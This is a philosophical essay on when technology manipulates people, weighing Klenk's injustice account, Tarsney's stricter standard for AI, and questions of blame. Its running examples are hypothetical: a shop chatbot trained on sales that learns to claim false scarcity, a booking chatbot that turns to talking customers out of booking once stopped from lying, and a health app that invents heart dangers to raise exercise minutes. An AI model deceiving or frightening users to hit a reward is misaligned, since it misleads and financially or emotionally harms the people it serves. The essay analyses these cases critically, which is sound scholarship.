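Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* analyses manipulation from the victim's side. It distinguishes manipulative behaviour (what a manipulator does) from manipulated behaviour (what the victim does, believes or feels as a result). On Klenk's account, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way.

Klenk compares several versions of *Othello*. If Othello believed in Desdemona's affair because of a bad dream, his belief would be tragic, but we wouldn't call it manipulated. We would if Iago's scheming had produced the belief, even if Desdemona really had been unfaithful. And if Iago were a cyborg, what happened to Othello would seem the same. Klenk concludes that technology can leave people manipulated even if it has no intentions and so can't be manipulative itself.

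The words "in the right way" exclude some side effects of injustice. In a case from David Enoch, kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar with almost nothing but a piano, and she comes to love playing. Klenk thinks her passion isn't manipulated, because she could have acquired it in similar circumstances without any injustice.

Klenk also argues that an injustice doesn't need a culprit. In the 1970s, women struggled to make sense of sexual harassment and to tell others about it, partly because there was no shared term for it. Miranda Fricker counts this as an injustice, although no particular person or group was inflicting it. Technology can similarly contribute to injustice by making some beliefs and actions more likely than others. If people are entitled to the truth, Klenk says, a recommendation system that makes them more likely to believe falsehoods contributes to violating that entitlement.

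This argument depends heavily on what the entitlement covers. If people are entitled never to encounter falsehoods, then a broken stock display manipulates customers, because it also makes a false belief more likely. That is as odd as saying that mud manipulated Jane. It seems more plausible that people are entitled only to protection from falsehoods that somebody should have prevented, in which case we need to know what the shop owed its customers. This narrower entitlement also fits Fricker's example. Nobody had planned the gap in the language, but people could change the conditions that kept it open, just as a company can change what it rewards. A manipulative function isn't an injustice in itself, but it can help us trace a customer's false belief to an arrangement that somebody had a duty to fix.

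Klenk's account also covers too much to serve as a definition of manipulation. He accepts that if low underpasses unjustly keep some citizens from a public beach, the underpasses manipulate them. It seems more natural to say that the underpasses exclude them. His account is more convincing as a description of how technology can be part of an injustice than of what manipulation is.

### The same loss from three causes

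We can test these views by keeping the customer's experience the same and changing only its cause. In each case below, the camera shop's chatbot tells him there are "only two left" when the warehouse has 340. He believes it, hurries, and buys a camera he can't afford.

- **Accident:** a freak fault changes the figure in the stock database to two for a day, and the chatbot repeats it.
- **Selected function:** the chatbot learned the line because it misled customers into buying, and nobody at the shop has noticed.
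- **Intention:** the manager told the chatbot to say it, knowing that it was false.

| | Accident | Selected function | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence bad for him? | Yes | Yes, equally | Yes, equally |
| Does it damage his rational agency? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has someone treated him as a thing? | No | Not by choosing the line, but perhaps by not caring how the chatbot sells | Yes |
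| Does an injustice explain his choice? | No, if the shop took proper care | Yes, if the shop should have prevented it | Yes |
| Is someone to blame? | No | It depends on what the shop could have known | Yes, the manager |

The manipulative function does not add to the harm, because he has the same false belief, camera and overdraft as he would have after the accident.

One could object that the intentional case takes something extra from the customer, because it subjects him to the manager's will. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss a family of views on which being subject to another agent's will makes a significant difference to a person's freedom and moral responsibility. If such a view is correct, the manager affected the customer's freedom in a way the database fault did not. But a selected function is more like the database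 fault than the manager's plan in this respect, because nobody has decided what the customer should believe.

The verdict on that case depends on how the shop trained and tested the chatbot. If its engineers tested the chatbot sensibly and had no reason to suspect the line, it is hard to say what they did wrong, although the shop may still owe the customer a refund. If they rewarded sales and never looked at how the chatbot made those sales, the customer has a good complaint. The function is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

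### A stricter standard for machines

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, thinks the output of AI systems should meet a stricter standard than the one we apply to people. We tolerate a car maker that advertises its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won another from a more credible organisation, because buyers expect selective advertising and human advertisers aren't vastly cleverer than their customers. Both protections may fail against AI, which can write to millions of people individually and may become far more persuasive than any human. People may also come to trust it too much. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that they could easily send him past particular billboards.

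He defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. He wants conditions that researchers could create or at least approximate. The camera shop could do this by showing customers the true stock and letting them decide the next day.

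All three versions of "only two left" fail this standard, including the accident. Treating the accident like the other two would be a serious fault in a theory of wrongdoing, but it is sensible in a standard for products. A food inspector can close a dirty kitchen without deciding whether the cook meant harm. A company that ignores a reasonable standard may be wronging its customers, but the wrong would lie in neglecting its duties rather than in the function of its chatbot's behaviour.

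Tarsney sets aside what goes on inside a system because a harmful effect is dangerous whatever produced it. But he adds in a footnote that a system's mental states might help predict its behaviour, since one that intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not. Knowing the function of a system's behaviour may also help predict what it will do.

### Function as a sign of recurring risk

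Suppose that 10,000 customers a month ask about the camera and that the false line adds four sales for every 100 of them, as in the shop's earlier trial. A database fault that lasts one day reaches about 330 customers and causes about 13 extra sales, while a habit that lasts a year causes 4,800. A fault can also err in either direction, for instance by reporting 340 cameras when only two are left, whereas a habit that persists because it rushes people will keep erring in the direction that does so.

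The two problems also need different fixes. Once an engineer corrects the database, the false claim stops. But if she deletes the line and keeps rewarding sales in the same way, training may well produce another trick. This happened when a chatbot that could no longer lie about failed bookings began talking customers out of booking.

But a manipulative function is only a sign of this risk. If nobody repairs the database, the fault can mislead as many customers as the habit does. And a habit can keep its function after it no longer works on anyone. To estimate the danger, we also need to know how many people a behaviour reaches, how much they lose, and whether the pressure that produced it remains.

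Risk affects what people ought to do, even though it isn't the same as wrongness. A dog that has learned to knock children over because they drop their ice creams does no wrong, however often it does this. Its owner may have done no wrong the first time either, but if she knows about the habit and still lets the dog loose in a playground, she wrongs the next child it knocks over. The habit's function, getting ice cream, matters because it gives her a reason to expect the habit to continue. Similarly, a company that learns why its chatbot's false claim succeeds can no longer treat each misled customer as bad luck.

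### Who is to blame?

Jongepier and Klenk observe that people who learn of manipulation online more often feel confused, powerless or tired than resentful. Blaming the chatbot wouldn't help much. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a moral agent doesn't have to be conscious but does need other capacities, including moral concepts and responsiveness to moral reasons. A machine might therefore become a moral agent one day. But training a chatbot to say whatever sells doesn't give it these capacities, so a manipulative function is no evidence that it deserves blame.

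The people who develop and deploy an AI system may know very different amounts about how it influences users. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024) warns that generative AI makes unwitting manipulation more likely, because people without bad intentions can use it to influence others in ways they wouldn't have chosen. A shop owner who rents a chatbot and has never seen its training data has a better excuse than the developer who decided what to reward. The developer's excuse gets weaker as evidence accumulates that rewarding approval or sales can produce manipulative tactics.

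A developer who knows that her best-selling line is false can't excuse keeping it on the grounds that every wording influences customers somehow and one of them was bound to sell best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of deliberate "nudges" with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers there can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes. A developer who doesn't know which wording will sell best isn't like that applicant.

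If nobody could reasonably have known about the tactic, there may be no one to blame for it. Klenk accepts that his account can leave such gaps, but thinks we should concentrate on who has a responsibility to prevent manipulation in future. That is good advice for a regulator, but less satisfying for the customer who wants to know whether he can return the camera. The shop seems to owe him a refund even if no one is to blame, because it has his money as a result of a false statement made on its behalf.

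### New tricks

An influence can also be wrong without having a selected function. Suppose a salesman notices a customer's mourning band and, on the spur of the moment, claims that his own father died last year and that he would give anything for better pictures of him. His father is alive. Neither the salesman nor anyone he has learned from has tried this before, and he leaves the job the next day. The story has no function by selection because it had no earlier success, but he has plainly wronged the customer.

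Artiga and Paternotte, and Krstić, could answer that the story gets its function from the salesman's intention. That is a reasonable use of "function", but in this case only the intention makes the influence wrong. Some wrongs involve neither kind of function. If the shop knows that its stock display is broken and doesn't fix it for months out of laziness, it wrongs the customers who rely on the display, even though nobody wanted the display to mislead them and the shop didn't keep it for that purpose.

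### Frightening people for their own good

A health app might be trained with a reward for each minute its users exercise, and learn to tell them that a single day without exercise puts their hearts in danger. This is false for most users, and the message works by frightening them, so it has a manipulative function. But a user who walks every day for a year because of the message may be much healthier.

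If manipulation were wrong only because it harms people, she would have little to complain about except needless worry. Few philosophers accept this, since people object to being tricked even when they benefit. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, holds that a manipulative act can be good, for example when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. He also describes how his mother told his father, who had a fatal brain tumour, that the doctors had found nothing serious, and he doesn't know whether she was wrong to lie.

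His mother at least knew the man she was lying to, whereas the app's message persists because it increases minutes of exercise, and it would do that just as well for someone with an injured knee or an unhealthy obsession with exercise. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* exercise and, at most, selection *of* better health. Whether a function is benevolent therefore depends on what the training measured, however good the company's intentions were.

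Tarsney opposes such messages even when they help. He uses the similar example of exaggerating the short-term health benefits of exercise, and argues that allowing AI systems to mislead people for their own good would mean training them to promote the values of their developers or regulators. On his definitions, the message is deceptive because it leads the user away from an accurate belief. Whether it is also manipulative depends on what she would choose after learning the facts. It is not manipulative if she would choose to walk every day, but it is if she would rather spend the time reading.

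Fear can be a reasonable response to danger, so a frightening message does not always work by a defective route. If the app warned only users whose hearts were actually at risk, and training kept the warning because it helped them understand that risk, the warning's function would be to inform them.

A user might also ask for the exaggeration. Suppose she knows that she ignores gentle reminders, so she turns on a setting that the app clearly describes as overstating the danger. One wet evening she half believes the message and goes for a walk. The message still works through a fear that the facts don't justify, and training may have kept it for that reason. But it is hard to see how anyone has wronged her.
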